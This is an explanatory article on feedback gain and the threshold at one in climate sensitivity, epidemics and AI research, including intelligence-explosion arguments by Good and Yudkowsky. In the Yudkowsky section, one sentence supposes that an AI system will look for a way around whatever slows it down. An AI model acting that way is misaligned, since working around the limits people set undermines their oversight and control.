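# Estimating feedback gain in climate, epidemics and AI progress

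## Feedback, gain and the threshold at one

Feedback occurs when part of a system's output returns to it as an input. Feedback is positive if it reinforces the original change, whether or not the result is desirable, and negative if it opposes the change. For example, positive feedback occurs when warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and warms the air further. It also occurs when a person with measles infects others, who then infect more people. At AI companies, engineers use AI systems to write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next AI systems.

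Climate scientists, epidemiologists and, more recently, economists who study AI each use a number to measure the strength of a feedback loop. In all three fields, something important changes when that number passes one. School algebra is enough to derive this threshold.

### Adding up the rounds

Suppose that something pushes a system by one unit, and that a fraction f of every push comes back as a further push in the same direction. This fraction is the feedback factor. If f is 0.5, the first unit brings back half a unit, the half brings back a quarter, and so on. The total response is

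1 + f + f² + f³ + …

Call the total G and multiply every term by f. The result is f + f² + f³ + …, which is the original series without its first term, so fG = G − 1. Rearranging gives

G = 1/(1 − f).

G is the gain: the total response divided by the response there would be without feedback. The derivation works only if the series has a finite total, and for positive feedback that means f below one. The running totals for three values of f look like this, counting the original push as the first term:

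| Terms added | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 | f = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.51 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 8.78 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 9.95 | 1,164 |
| Final total | 2 | 10 | none |

At a gain of 0.5, feedback doubles the push, and the response is nearly complete after ten terms. At 0.9, feedback multiplies the push by ten, and the response takes much longer to settle. Both are cases of bounded amplification, in which feedback enlarges the response but the response still settles. At 1.1, every round is larger than the one before, and growth continues without further help from outside, which is called runaway. Putting 1.1 into the formula gives −10, which is meaningless because the series has no finite total. A real runaway ends when it meets a limit that the series leaves out, such as a shortage of fuel or of people still to infect.

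When a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker it feeds, the sound can either fade or grow. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it grows in steps. If the two are thirty metres apart, each trip round the loop takes about a tenth of a second. When the amplifier is set low, each returning sound is fainter than the last and the audience hears a slight ring. A slightly higher setting makes the sound grow into a howl, which stops getting louder only when the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

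So positive feedback does not by itself lead to runaway growth. Most positive feedback is bounded, and this kind is common in technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mention computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips. The table also shows why it is hard to judge a process early. After five terms, the totals for gains of 0.9 and 1.1 are 4.10 and 6.11, and an observer with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

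### Why precision matters near one

Suppose a researcher can measure f to within 0.05 either way. If the central estimate is 0.3, the gain is 1.43 and could be anywhere from 1.33 to 1.54, a range that hardly matters for most purposes. If the central estimate is 0.9, the gain is 10 and could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. The slope of the gain formula is 1/(1 − f)², the square of the gain, so an error of 0.01 in f changes the gain by about 0.02 in the first case and about 1 in the second. The range at 0.9 is also lopsided, extending 10 above the central gain but only 3.3 below it. If the error at 0.9 were 0.1 instead, f could be 1, where the gain has no finite value.

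Separate feedbacks add up inside the formula, and the results can be counterintuitive. In the textbook chapter *Feedback*, Frierson (2025) gives the example of a feedback with a factor of 0.4, which alone raises warming by 67 per cent. Two such feedbacks make the warming five times what it would have been without feedback. A third with a factor of 0.2 brings f to one.

### Three numbers and what happens at one

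| | Climate: feedback factor f | Epidemics: reproduction number R | AI research: returns to research r |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Fraction of a warming that returns as further warming | Average number of people whom one infected person infects | Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort |
| Below one | Temperature settles at a new level | Each round of infections is smaller than the last | Progress continues but slows |
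| At one | No new balance exists | New infections hold steady | Progress keeps a constant rate |
| Above one | Warming sustains itself | New infections multiply | Progress speeds up |

The last column holds only once AI systems do all of the research and the supply of computing power is fixed.

A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, and the climate normally stops warming when this extra loss offsets whatever caused the warming. Feedbacks hold back some of the extra heat. At f = 1 they hold back all of it, so the planet can keep warming without ever restoring the balance. Frierson adds that the formula's infinite temperature is more likely to mark the point where its assumption that feedback stays proportional to warming fails than to describe a real planet. Frierson puts the Earth's f at about 0.6, for a gain of 2.5.

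An epidemic follows the same series with people as the units. If 100 people are infected and R is 0.8, they infect 80 others, who infect 64, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 cases in all, since 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500. If R is 1.2, the 100 lead to 120 and then to 144. Epidemiologists usually watch the number of new cases, which switches from falling to rising as R passes 1. If R is only slightly above 1, growth can be very slow, and at 1.02 new cases take 35 rounds of infection to double.

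The threshold means something different for AI research than it does for climate. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours explains it to lay readers by asking whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. Software efficiency is, roughly, how much useful AI work a given stock of chips can do. Suppose that AI systems already do all the research. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. But the next doubling is also harder to find, and r measures how much harder.

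If r is 0.5, each doubling of software takes four times as much effort as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last: one year, then two, then four. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) says that with a return below one, each round of progress "buys less than the next round costs". If r is 1, the effort and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes a year. If r is 2, the effort rises by only 41 per cent while the workforce doubles, so the doublings take twelve months, then eight and a half, then six. This example leaves out the effort wasted when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, although the equation behind r allows for it.

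With an r of 0.8, AI progress would therefore continue ever more slowly, whereas an f of 0.8 would mean that it levels off at five times its starting point. A fixed staff of human researchers can make progress for years without feedback from AI, so growth alone does not show runaway feedback, and studies of AI progress focus on whether it accelerates. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration with chips and human staff held fixed. It would also end, because, as Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually fall below one as software approaches computational and physical limits.

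Small errors near the threshold also have different consequences for r than for f. Each doubling would take about 4 per cent longer than the last if r were 0.95, and about 3 per cent less time if r were 1.05. The two paths diverge in the long run, but they would be hard to tell apart for the first several doublings.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's question

The idea that AI progress might run away is older than any of these measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

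The series above casts doubt on that adverb. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the successor designs one that is 5 points better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one forever, as Good supposed, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good had shown that a loop exists but not how strong it is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

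In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined the strength of the feedback loop. He asked how much additional thinking an AI system would gain from "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its thinking to improve that thinking or to get more computing power, and whether those returns could be sustained.

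He illustrated the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, so it works like R. On 2 December the team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because amplification was still bounded, though k was approaching one. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later.

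Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a loop therefore depends on both its strength and its generation time, the time for one trip round. Fermi understood both well enough to calculate in advance between which layers of bricks the pile would go critical. Yudkowsky worried that nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

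Yudkowsky sketched three positions. On the most sceptical, returns shrink so fast that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If 1,000 units of thinking buy an improvement equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908 units, feeding those back in raises the improvement only to 6.915, where it stays. On the middle position, AI systems join an economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially, and the growth rate rises gradually. The third position is Good's explosion, which has two main arguments in its favour. Human evolution apparently did not need exponentially more selection for each further gain in intelligence, and people have never been able to reinvest their inventions in faster or larger brains, as an AI system could. Yudkowsky conceded that his short version of the evolutionary argument was grossly oversimplified.

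His metaphorical k does not exactly match r, because steady exponential growth corresponds to a k slightly above one but an r of exactly one. He also saw a limit to the reactor comparison. An AI system, or the company that runs it, will look for a way around whatever slows it down, whereas uranium does not try to push the control rod back out.

### Five ways to estimate the number

Fermi could calculate his threshold from known physics. For f, R and r, researchers have to rely on some mixture of five approaches.

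One way to estimate gain is to estimate each feedback separately and add them up. Climate scientists do this for water vapour, melting ice and clouds. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links along each loop, then add the loops together. This method shows how each part contributes to the total, but the total will leave out any link that nobody thought of.

Another way is to disturb the system and observe its response, as Fermi's team did with the rod. A large volcanic eruption disturbs the climate by dimming sunlight for a year or two. The observer needs to know the size of the disturbance and wait long enough for the response. Epidemiologists can often trace who infected whom instead, and calculate the average number of people each case infected. This gives R almost directly, provided they can tell one round of infection from the next.

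When researchers can't observe the individual rounds of feedback, they fit curves to the total over time. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared straight-line trends with faster-growing ones on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. But a curve can also bend upwards because the outside push has grown, for example through more spending on chips, with no change in the feedback. Even a speed-up that does come from feedback may be bounded. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the nonprofit METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up due to AI. That estimate is compatible with a feedback gain either below or above one.

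The fifth approach is to compare past episodes, such as ice ages, earlier epidemics and the history of other technologies. Yudkowsky drew on human evolution, chess programs and the long improvement of computer chips. Such episodes are valuable because they are complete, but they happened under different conditions. In the case of AI, no earlier technology has done the research on its own successor without people.

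## The climate feedback factor and what a runaway climate would need

Climate scientists call an outside push on a planet's temperature a forcing. They measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²), as the change in the balance between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends to space, before the surface warms or cools. Carbon dioxide produces a forcing by trapping outgoing heat, and a brighter Sun would produce one by delivering more energy. A feedback also changes this balance, but in response to a change in temperature.

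Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) put the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.93 W/m² in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the latest full assessment by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). After such a doubling, the planet has to warm until it sends an extra 3.93 W/m² to space. If only temperature changed, each degree of warming would send out about 3.22 W/m² more, which is called the Planck response. Dividing 3.93 by 3.22 gives 1.2 °C of warming without feedback.

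### Adding up the feedbacks

The largest feedback comes from water vapour. Each degree of warming adds enough vapour to trap about 1.8 W/m² more heat, and satellite observations and climate models give closely matching figures.

Changes in the lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height, reduce warming overall. In the tropics, the upper air warms more than the surface, so the planet loses more heat, because heat escapes to space more easily from high up. The pattern reverses near the poles, but the tropical effect is larger, and the overall feedback is −0.5 W/m² per degree. Researchers usually combine this feedback with the water vapour feedback because the two offset each other. The textbook chapter *Feedback* explains that models with a stronger water vapour feedback also tend to have a more negative lapse rate feedback, so the sum is better known than either part.

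Warming also melts snow and sea ice, exposing darker land and water that absorb more sunlight. The global effect is smaller than changes in the Arctic might suggest, partly because the atmosphere and clouds reduce the effect of a change in surface reflectivity by about two-thirds.

Clouds are the hardest to assess, since they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. Forster and colleagues added up seven cloud effects. The two largest, each about 0.2 W/m² per degree, amplify warming. High clouds rise as the air warms and stay at about the same temperature, so they radiate no more heat even though the surface is hotter. Low clouds over subtropical oceans become scarcer and reflect less sunlight. The broad, flat tops of tropical storm clouds probably shrink and let more heat out, which reduces warming, though Forster and colleagues have low confidence in this.

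Dividing each feedback by 3.22 gives its contribution to f. The IPCC's "very likely" ranges have at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Feedback | W/m² per °C of warming | Very likely range | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and lapse rate | 1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Surface reflectivity | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Clouds | 0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 0.13 |
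| Vegetation and air chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Sum of central values | 2.06 | | 0.64 |

With f at 0.64, the gain is 2.8, and the 1.2 °C of warming becomes 3.4 °C. Forster and colleagues' overall best estimate is slightly lower, at 3 °C, because they also weighed evidence from recorded warming and ancient climates. An estimate of 3 °C corresponds to an f of 0.59. This difference of 0.05 in f changes the expected warming by about 0.4 °C.

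### Swapped names and the choice of reference

In *Why is climate sensitivity so unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker follow the convention in electronics, calling f the feedback factor and G the gain. They note that much of the climate literature reverses these names. With the names reversed, Earth has a "feedback factor" of 2.8 and a "gain" of 0.64, and a reader who mistook the 2.8 for f would conclude that the climate was already running away.

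The value of f also depends on the choice of reference system, an imaginary planet without the feedbacks to compare with the real one. In the calculation above, the reference planet warms but its air gains no moisture. Another reasonable choice is to keep relative humidity constant, so that the air stays equally close to saturation. The air then takes up more vapour as it warms, which Forster and colleagues estimate holds back 1.36 W/m² per degree. With this extra vapour included, the reference planet sheds only 1.86 W/m² per degree and warms by 2.1 °C when carbon dioxide doubles. The remaining feedbacks add up to 0.70 W/m² per degree, so f is 0.38 and the gain is 1.6, but the final warming is still 3.4 °C.

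So the same planet can have an f of 0.64 or 0.38, depending on the reference. Both versions of f would reach 1 at the same point, but they give different impressions of how close that point is, so two estimates of f are comparable only if they use the same reference.

The researcher also has to decide which processes to count as feedbacks. Warming affects how much carbon dioxide land and oceans absorb or release, but Forster and colleagues take the amount in the air as given, so they count any extra carbon dioxide as forcing. Their feedback total also leaves out the slow retreat of the ice sheets, which would very likely add to warming over thousands of years.

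### Why the total is below one

For each degree of warming, the Planck response sends an extra 3.22 W/m² to space, and the feedbacks hold back 2.06. The planet therefore loses 1.16 W/m² more than before, which eventually stops the warming. Climate scientists often report this as a net feedback of −1.16. It is negative even though f is positive because they count the Planck response as one of the feedbacks, whereas the formula for f treats it as the reference.

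For f to reach one, the feedbacks would have to hold back another 1.16 W/m² per degree, almost three times the estimated effect of clouds. If every feedback in the table were at the top of its range, the total would be 3.29, just enough to pass the threshold, but four separate estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. Forster and colleagues treat the errors as independent and conclude that the net feedback is "virtually certain" to be negative, the IPCC's term for a probability of at least 99 per cent.

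### The runaway greenhouse

This stability depends on a warmer surface sending more heat to space. On a sufficiently hot and wet planet, it no longer does.

Much of the heat that leaves Earth now escapes through a band of infrared wavelengths that water vapour absorbs only weakly. As the planet warms and more water evaporates, the vapour gradually blocks this band too. Heat can then escape only from the upper part of the lower atmosphere. In air that is mostly steam, condensation ties temperature to pressure, so the layer that radiates to space always has about the same temperature. Further evaporation adds gas below this layer without changing it. The surface keeps getting hotter, but the planet doesn't lose heat any faster.

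Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated this ceiling on outgoing radiation at 282 W/m², below the 310 W/m² that earlier work had settled on. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a published range of 280 to 310 W/m² for a planet of Earth's mass. If a planet absorbs more sunlight than the ceiling allows it to radiate, it warms and its oceans evaporate completely. The warming stops at a surface temperature of roughly 1,100 °C, when the planet is hot enough to radiate at shorter wavelengths that pass through the steam.

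The familiar water vapour feedback reduces the extra heat that escapes with each degree of warming. Once the escaping heat reaches its ceiling, further warming releases no more, so f is one and climate sensitivity is in effect infinite. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, therefore warn against treating the runaway as the same feedback taken further. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) simulated the runaway in a three-dimensional climate model. The study increased the sunlight in steps until the runaway began, then held it constant, and the warming continued as the ocean evaporated.

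Venus probably went through a runaway climate. It receives nearly twice as much sunlight as Earth and has almost no water left. Its remaining hydrogen contains about a hundred times Earth's proportion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Losing an ocean's worth of water could explain this, because when sunlight breaks water apart, ordinary hydrogen escapes to space more easily than deuterium.

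### Why emissions are unlikely to cause it

Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, well below the limit on outgoing radiation. Extra carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter, but once the climate has settled, the planet again radiates only as much as it absorbs. Emissions therefore do little to bring outgoing radiation closer to the limit. A darker planet would come closer because it would absorb more sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that to reach the limit, the share of sunlight Earth reflects would have to fall from 30 to 16 per cent, which would add 45 W/m² of absorbed sunlight. Removing every low cloud would supply 25 W/m² of this, and replacing all land with ocean would supply another 5.

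But Goldblatt and colleagues later calculated that a cloudless steam atmosphere would absorb 294 W/m² under today's Sun, more than the 282 W/m² it could radiate. Earth might therefore have a second stable climate at its present distance from the Sun, hot enough to kill all life. In their model, the two climates are separated by a range of temperatures at which the planet loses more heat than it absorbs and so cools back down towards today's climate. Greenhouse gases shrink this barrier.

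| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Scenario | Height of barrier (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | Before industry | 24 |
| 936 | Year 2100 with high emissions | 18 |
| 3,000 | Rapid burning of the large fossil fuel reserves | 8 |
| 30,000 | Arbitrary extreme | none |

These heights are rough, because the model represents low clouds by brightening the ground and leaves out high clouds. The Eocene, about 50 million years ago, offers some independent reassurance. The air then contained a few thousand parts per million of carbon dioxide and the planet was about 10 °C warmer than now, yet no runaway followed. Goldblatt and colleagues conclude that foreseeable emissions are unlikely to cause one. In older calculations, no runaway occurred even with about a hundred times as much carbon dioxide as there is air in today's atmosphere.

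Calculations that treat the atmosphere as a single column also miss the differences between regions. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, used a three-dimensional model and found that dry air sinking over the subtropics lets heat escape at rates above the ceiling for saturated air. Clouds amplified the warming, contrary to what earlier researchers had expected. The runaway began when incoming sunlight reached 375 W/m², compared with 341 today. These figures include the sunlight that the planet reflects, so they are not comparable with the 282 W/m² ceiling. The Sun is slowly brightening, but Leconte and colleagues estimate that incoming sunlight will take at least a billion years to reach 375 W/m².

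Even without a runaway, warming could be disastrous. Goldblatt and Watson could not exclude an abrupt shift to a "moist greenhouse", a stable climate (with f below one) that is far hotter than today's and has much more water vapour high in the atmosphere. According to one calculation they cite, this shift would require more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which is probably more than burning all conventional fossil fuels would produce.

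### Snowball Earth

Feedback can also run away towards cold. When the planet cools, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further. This is the surface reflectivity feedback in reverse, and at present it contributes only 0.11 to f. Most of today's ice is near the poles, where sunlight is weak. As ice moves towards the equator, each degree of latitude it crosses has a larger area and gets stronger sunlight, so the feedback strengthens. If the other feedbacks stayed as they are, the ice feedback would have to become just over four times as strong for f to reach one. The ice would then keep advancing without any further push until it covered the whole planet.

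Earth appears to have frozen over in this way more than 600 million years ago, when the Sun was about 6 per cent dimmer. Thawing it was much harder than undoing the original cooling, because an ice-covered planet absorbs so little sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues estimate that it required an atmosphere of about 10 per cent carbon dioxide, more than two hundred times today's concentration. They describe frozen, temperate and steam climates that are all stable under the same Sun, with a planet's history determining which one it has.

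### How f changes with the climate

The ice reflectivity feedback is modest today, becomes dominant as a snowball Earth begins, and disappears on a planet with no ice. The feedback factor f therefore depends on the climate's temperature, and a measured value predicts the response only to disturbances too small to change that climate much.

It is less clear how quickly f changes near today's temperature. Roe and Baker estimated that 3 °C of warming would lower it by about 0.01, but they considered only the Planck response and water vapour. In *The shape of things to come*, a 2008 presentation, they cite a study that also included clouds and the lapse rate and found a change of about 0.1 for 4 °C. Other models they cite differed even in the direction of the change. As the planet warmed, climate sensitivity rose by 40 per cent in one and fell by 20 per cent in another.

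Forster and colleagues drew on more models and on evidence from ancient climates, and they have high confidence that sensitivity increases as the planet warms. Stronger water vapour and cloud feedbacks are the main cause, and the loss of snow and ice offsets part of the increase. The estimates vary too widely for them to say how large the increase is.

The amount of sunlight needed to start a runaway also differs between planets. *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) varied the location of surface water on a simulated Earth-sized planet. With water everywhere, the runaway began at about 130 per cent of the sunlight Earth receives. With the tropics dry and water only at high latitudes, it took as much as 180 per cent.

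Goldblatt and Watson asked whether there would be warning signs before a runaway. If the climate approached the ceiling smoothly, its sensitivity would rise, and each addition of carbon dioxide would cause more warming than the last. But several of the models they reviewed jump from one stable climate to another, and they concluded that it is not obvious what warning sign to look for.

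## How climate sensitivity is estimated and why its upper end is uncertain

In 1979 a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and judged it at least two-thirds likely to contain the true value. Researchers can't double carbon dioxide and wait for the oceans to reach equilibrium, so they infer this eventual warming, called climate sensitivity, from models, cloud behaviour, the warming so far and traces of ancient climates. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) weighed all of this evidence and produced a narrower range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*.

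### Gregory's method

Climate models can run the experiment that nobody can perform on Earth, but the simulated ocean takes more than a thousand years to settle. In 2004, Jonathan Gregory and other climate scientists published a method that needs only about 150 simulated years.

The researcher suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in the model, then records each year how much the surface has warmed so far and the size of the energy imbalance. The imbalance is how much more energy the planet absorbs than it sends to space. It is largest at the start and shrinks as the planet warms. On a graph of imbalance against warming, the yearly points lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line to an imbalance of zero gives the eventual warming.

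With the central values Sherwood and colleagues use, the imbalance would start at 8.0 W/m² and shrink by 1.30 W/m² for each degree of warming, falling to 4.1 W/m² after 3 °C and to zero at 6.2 °C. Quadrupling CO₂ is two doublings, so the sensitivity is half of 6.2 °C, or 3.1 °C.

This works only if the line stays straight. It bends in the models researchers have run long enough to check, and the median eventual warming is 17 per cent higher than the median estimated from the first 150 years. Some of that difference arises because the models are more sensitive in the hotter climate produced by quadrupling carbon dioxide. For a doubling, the gap averages 6 per cent. Sherwood and colleagues adopted the 150-year figure as their definition of sensitivity.

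The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the model. Researchers have tried the same regression on satellite measurements of how Earth's energy imbalance varies from year to year. For 2001 to 2013, the extra heat lost per degree of warming came out at 1.18 W/m², with a standard error of 0.58. Adding two years of data changed it to 0.27, with a standard error of 0.47. Dividing the 4.0 W/m² from a doubling of CO₂ by these two numbers gives sensitivities of 3.4 °C and almost 15 °C. The errors are wide enough that the two results are consistent, but they show that a short record constrains sensitivity only weakly. Sherwood and colleagues used these measurements mainly to check that they had not overlooked a large feedback.

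### Process studies and the long upper tail

Process studies estimate the feedbacks one at a time. For low clouds over tropical oceans, for example, researchers use satellites to see how cloud cover changes when the water below is warmer than usual, and they simulate small patches of cloud in much finer detail than a global model can. Sherwood and colleagues added up the results, assuming that errors in different feedbacks are independent. They concluded that the planet sheds 1.30 W/m² more for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Most of the uncertainty comes from clouds.

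This symmetric error produces an asymmetric range for sensitivity. The median is 3.1 °C, and the middle two-thirds of the probability lies between 2.3 and 4.6 °C, or from 0.8 °C below the median to 1.5 °C above it.

Roe and Baker explained this asymmetry in 2007. Two earlier studies had calculated f for different collections of climate models and found averages of 0.62 and 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14. Roe and Baker's illustration assumed that f follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and that warming without feedback is 1.2 °C.

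| Standard deviations from the centre | f | Gain | Warming from a doubling (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| +1 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| +2 | 0.91 | 11.1 | 13.3 |

Equal steps in f produce larger and larger steps in warming. To get from 2 to 2.5 °C, f has to rise by 0.12, but a rise of only 0.03 is enough to get from 8 to 10 °C. In general, if h(f) is the probability density of f, the density for a warming of T degrees is

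(1.2/T²) × h(1 − 1.2/T).

The first factor is how much f changes per degree of warming. It is inversely proportional to the square of the warming, so at the high end a small amount of probability is spread over many degrees. The second factor is how plausible the f that would produce that warming is. Roe and Baker fitted this formula to sensitivity distributions that other researchers had obtained by various methods, and it matched most of them well.

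Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range. If research cut the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of a sensitivity above 8 °C would fall from 16 per cent to 2 per cent. But the chance of one between 4.5 and 8 °C would stay at 18 per cent, because as much probability would move into that interval from above as would leave it. Roe said in a University of Washington news release that "uncertainty and sensitivity have to go hand in hand." Halving the standard deviation again, to 0.05, would cut the 18 per cent to 5 per cent. The conclusion therefore holds for errors of the size they found in the literature, from 0.10 to 0.35, but would fail if researchers could measure feedbacks much more precisely.

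Sherwood and colleagues' process evidence from 2020 implies an f of about 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the spread has not narrowed since 2007. However, the 2007 figure measured only the disagreement among models, while the 2020 figure also allows for errors that models might share.

### Objections to the long tail

One objection to the formula is that it gives infinite warming at f = 1 only because it treats f as a constant. If f falls as the planet warms, the warming stays finite whatever value f starts from. If f dropped by 0.1 for every 4 °C of warming, for example, most of the long tail would disappear. A starting value of 0.78 would lead to 3.8 °C of warming instead of 5.5 °C, and a starting value of 1 would lead to only 6.9 °C.

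Roe and Baker had anticipated this and calculated that removing the asymmetry would take changes in f about 25 times as large as their estimate of roughly 0.01 for every 3 °C. At their estimated rate, a starting f of 0.78 still leads to 5.1 °C of warming, and a starting f of 1 leads to a finite but very large 19 °C. They accepted that other nonlinear effects might be stronger, but expected these to add to the uncertainty in f without changing the basic shape of the distribution.

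The objection also depends on f falling with warming. If f rises instead, as Forster and colleagues' assessment implies, the nonlinear terms make the tail longer.

Another objection is that the bell curve, with Roe and Baker's numbers, assigns a probability of 0.4 per cent to an f of one or more, which would mean that today's climate was already unstable. Roe and Baker acknowledged that the most extreme part of the tail is therefore a product of the assumed distribution, but replied that a distribution without extreme values gives much the same result for the range just above 4.5 °C. RealClimate's *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), a commentary by climate scientists, agreed that the tail would remain unless the errors in f had a very different distribution from the one assumed. It also noted that papers from the 1980s had already reported essentially the same result.

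RealClimate made the more practical criticism that other evidence can rule out high sensitivities directly, even if uncertainty about feedbacks limits what researchers can learn by studying them. A 2006 study had combined twentieth-century observations with evidence from the last ice age and found a high probability that sensitivity was below 4.5 °C. The evidence from ancient climates is mixed, though. The Eocene was so warm that modellers struggled to reproduce it, and a modest rise in f at that time could explain why.

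### The energy budget since the nineteenth century

The warming so far is the most direct evidence. If researchers know how hard people have pushed the climate and how much it has warmed, they can calculate

sensitivity = forcing from a doubling × warming so far / (forcing so far − energy imbalance).

The denominator is the forcing that warming has already offset. Between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018, the surface warmed by 1.03 °C, the forcing rose by about 1.83 W/m² and the imbalance rose by 0.6 W/m², so warming had offset 1.23 W/m². Using a forcing of 4.0 W/m² for a doubling of CO₂ gives a sensitivity of 3.3 °C.

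The main weakness of this calculation is its estimate of the forcing. Burning fuel releases greenhouse gases and also aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Their cooling effect offsets some of the greenhouse forcing, and nobody has measured it directly. Sherwood and colleagues' central estimate is about −1.2 W/m². With an older IPCC estimate of about −0.7 W/m², the total forcing rises to 2.27 W/m² and the calculated sensitivity falls to 2.5 °C. If aerosols have cooled the planet much more than either estimate implies, a small net forcing has caused all the observed warming and the climate must be very sensitive. The denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in it change the result enormously, just as small errors in f do when f is near one. The calculation's 5 to 95 per cent range for sensitivity is 1.9 to 14.4 °C.

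The record rules out low values much better than high ones. The planet has already warmed by about 1 °C, though the forcing is almost certainly smaller than a doubling of CO₂ would cause and the planet has not finished responding to it. Sherwood and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against a sensitivity of about 1.5 °C or less.

### Why the warming so far can mislead

The surface warms slowly because the ocean takes up more than 95 per cent of the excess energy. Dividing the warming so far by the full forcing of 1.83 W/m², without accounting for this delay, gives a sensitivity of 2.3 °C instead of 3.3 °C. Ocean temperature measurements now give a good estimate of the energy imbalance, but researchers rely on models for the years before about 1950.

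The delay is also longer when feedback is stronger. In the simplest model of the ocean, a single well-mixed layer, the time needed to approach the final temperature is proportional to the gain, so a planet with an f of 0.78 takes about 60 per cent longer to settle than one with an f of 0.65. Both warm at nearly the same rate in the early years, because the forcing and the ocean's heat capacity set the initial pace. The difference in feedback affects the warming more later, so a climate that will eventually warm by 5.5 °C can for some time be hard to distinguish from one that will warm by 3.4 °C.

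Estimates corrected for the delay still face a second problem, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. The planet's heat loss depends on both how much the surface warms and where. In the western tropical Pacific, air rises from the warm water and carries heat high into the atmosphere. Extra warming there spreads through the upper air of the whole tropics, where heat escapes easily to space. The warmer upper air also helps low clouds form over the cooler parts of the ocean, and these clouds reflect sunlight. In the eastern Pacific, where air sinks, extra warming stays near the surface and breaks up the low clouds.

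Since the nineteenth century, the western Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where rising cold water has held temperatures down. Models, theory and evidence from past climates suggest that these regions will eventually catch up. If so, clouds have only temporarily limited the warming, and the feedback inferred from the historical record is too weak.

Researchers estimated the size of the effect by running six atmospheric models with the sea temperatures that ships and satellites recorded. In these runs, the models' apparent sensitivity was between 1.6 and 2.1 °C. When the same models simulated a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, their sensitivity was between 2.4 and 4.6 °C. Each model used the same physics in both cases, and only the pattern of warming differed.

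Sherwood and colleagues therefore reduced the heat loss per degree inferred from the record by 0.5 W/m², give or take 0.5. This raised the sensitivity that best fits the historical evidence from 2.5 to 3.8 °C. (The 2.5 °C is lower than the 3.3 °C calculated above because the distribution of possible aerosol forcings is lopsided.) After the correction, the record hardly excludes high values, and sensitivities as high as 20 °C remain compatible with it.

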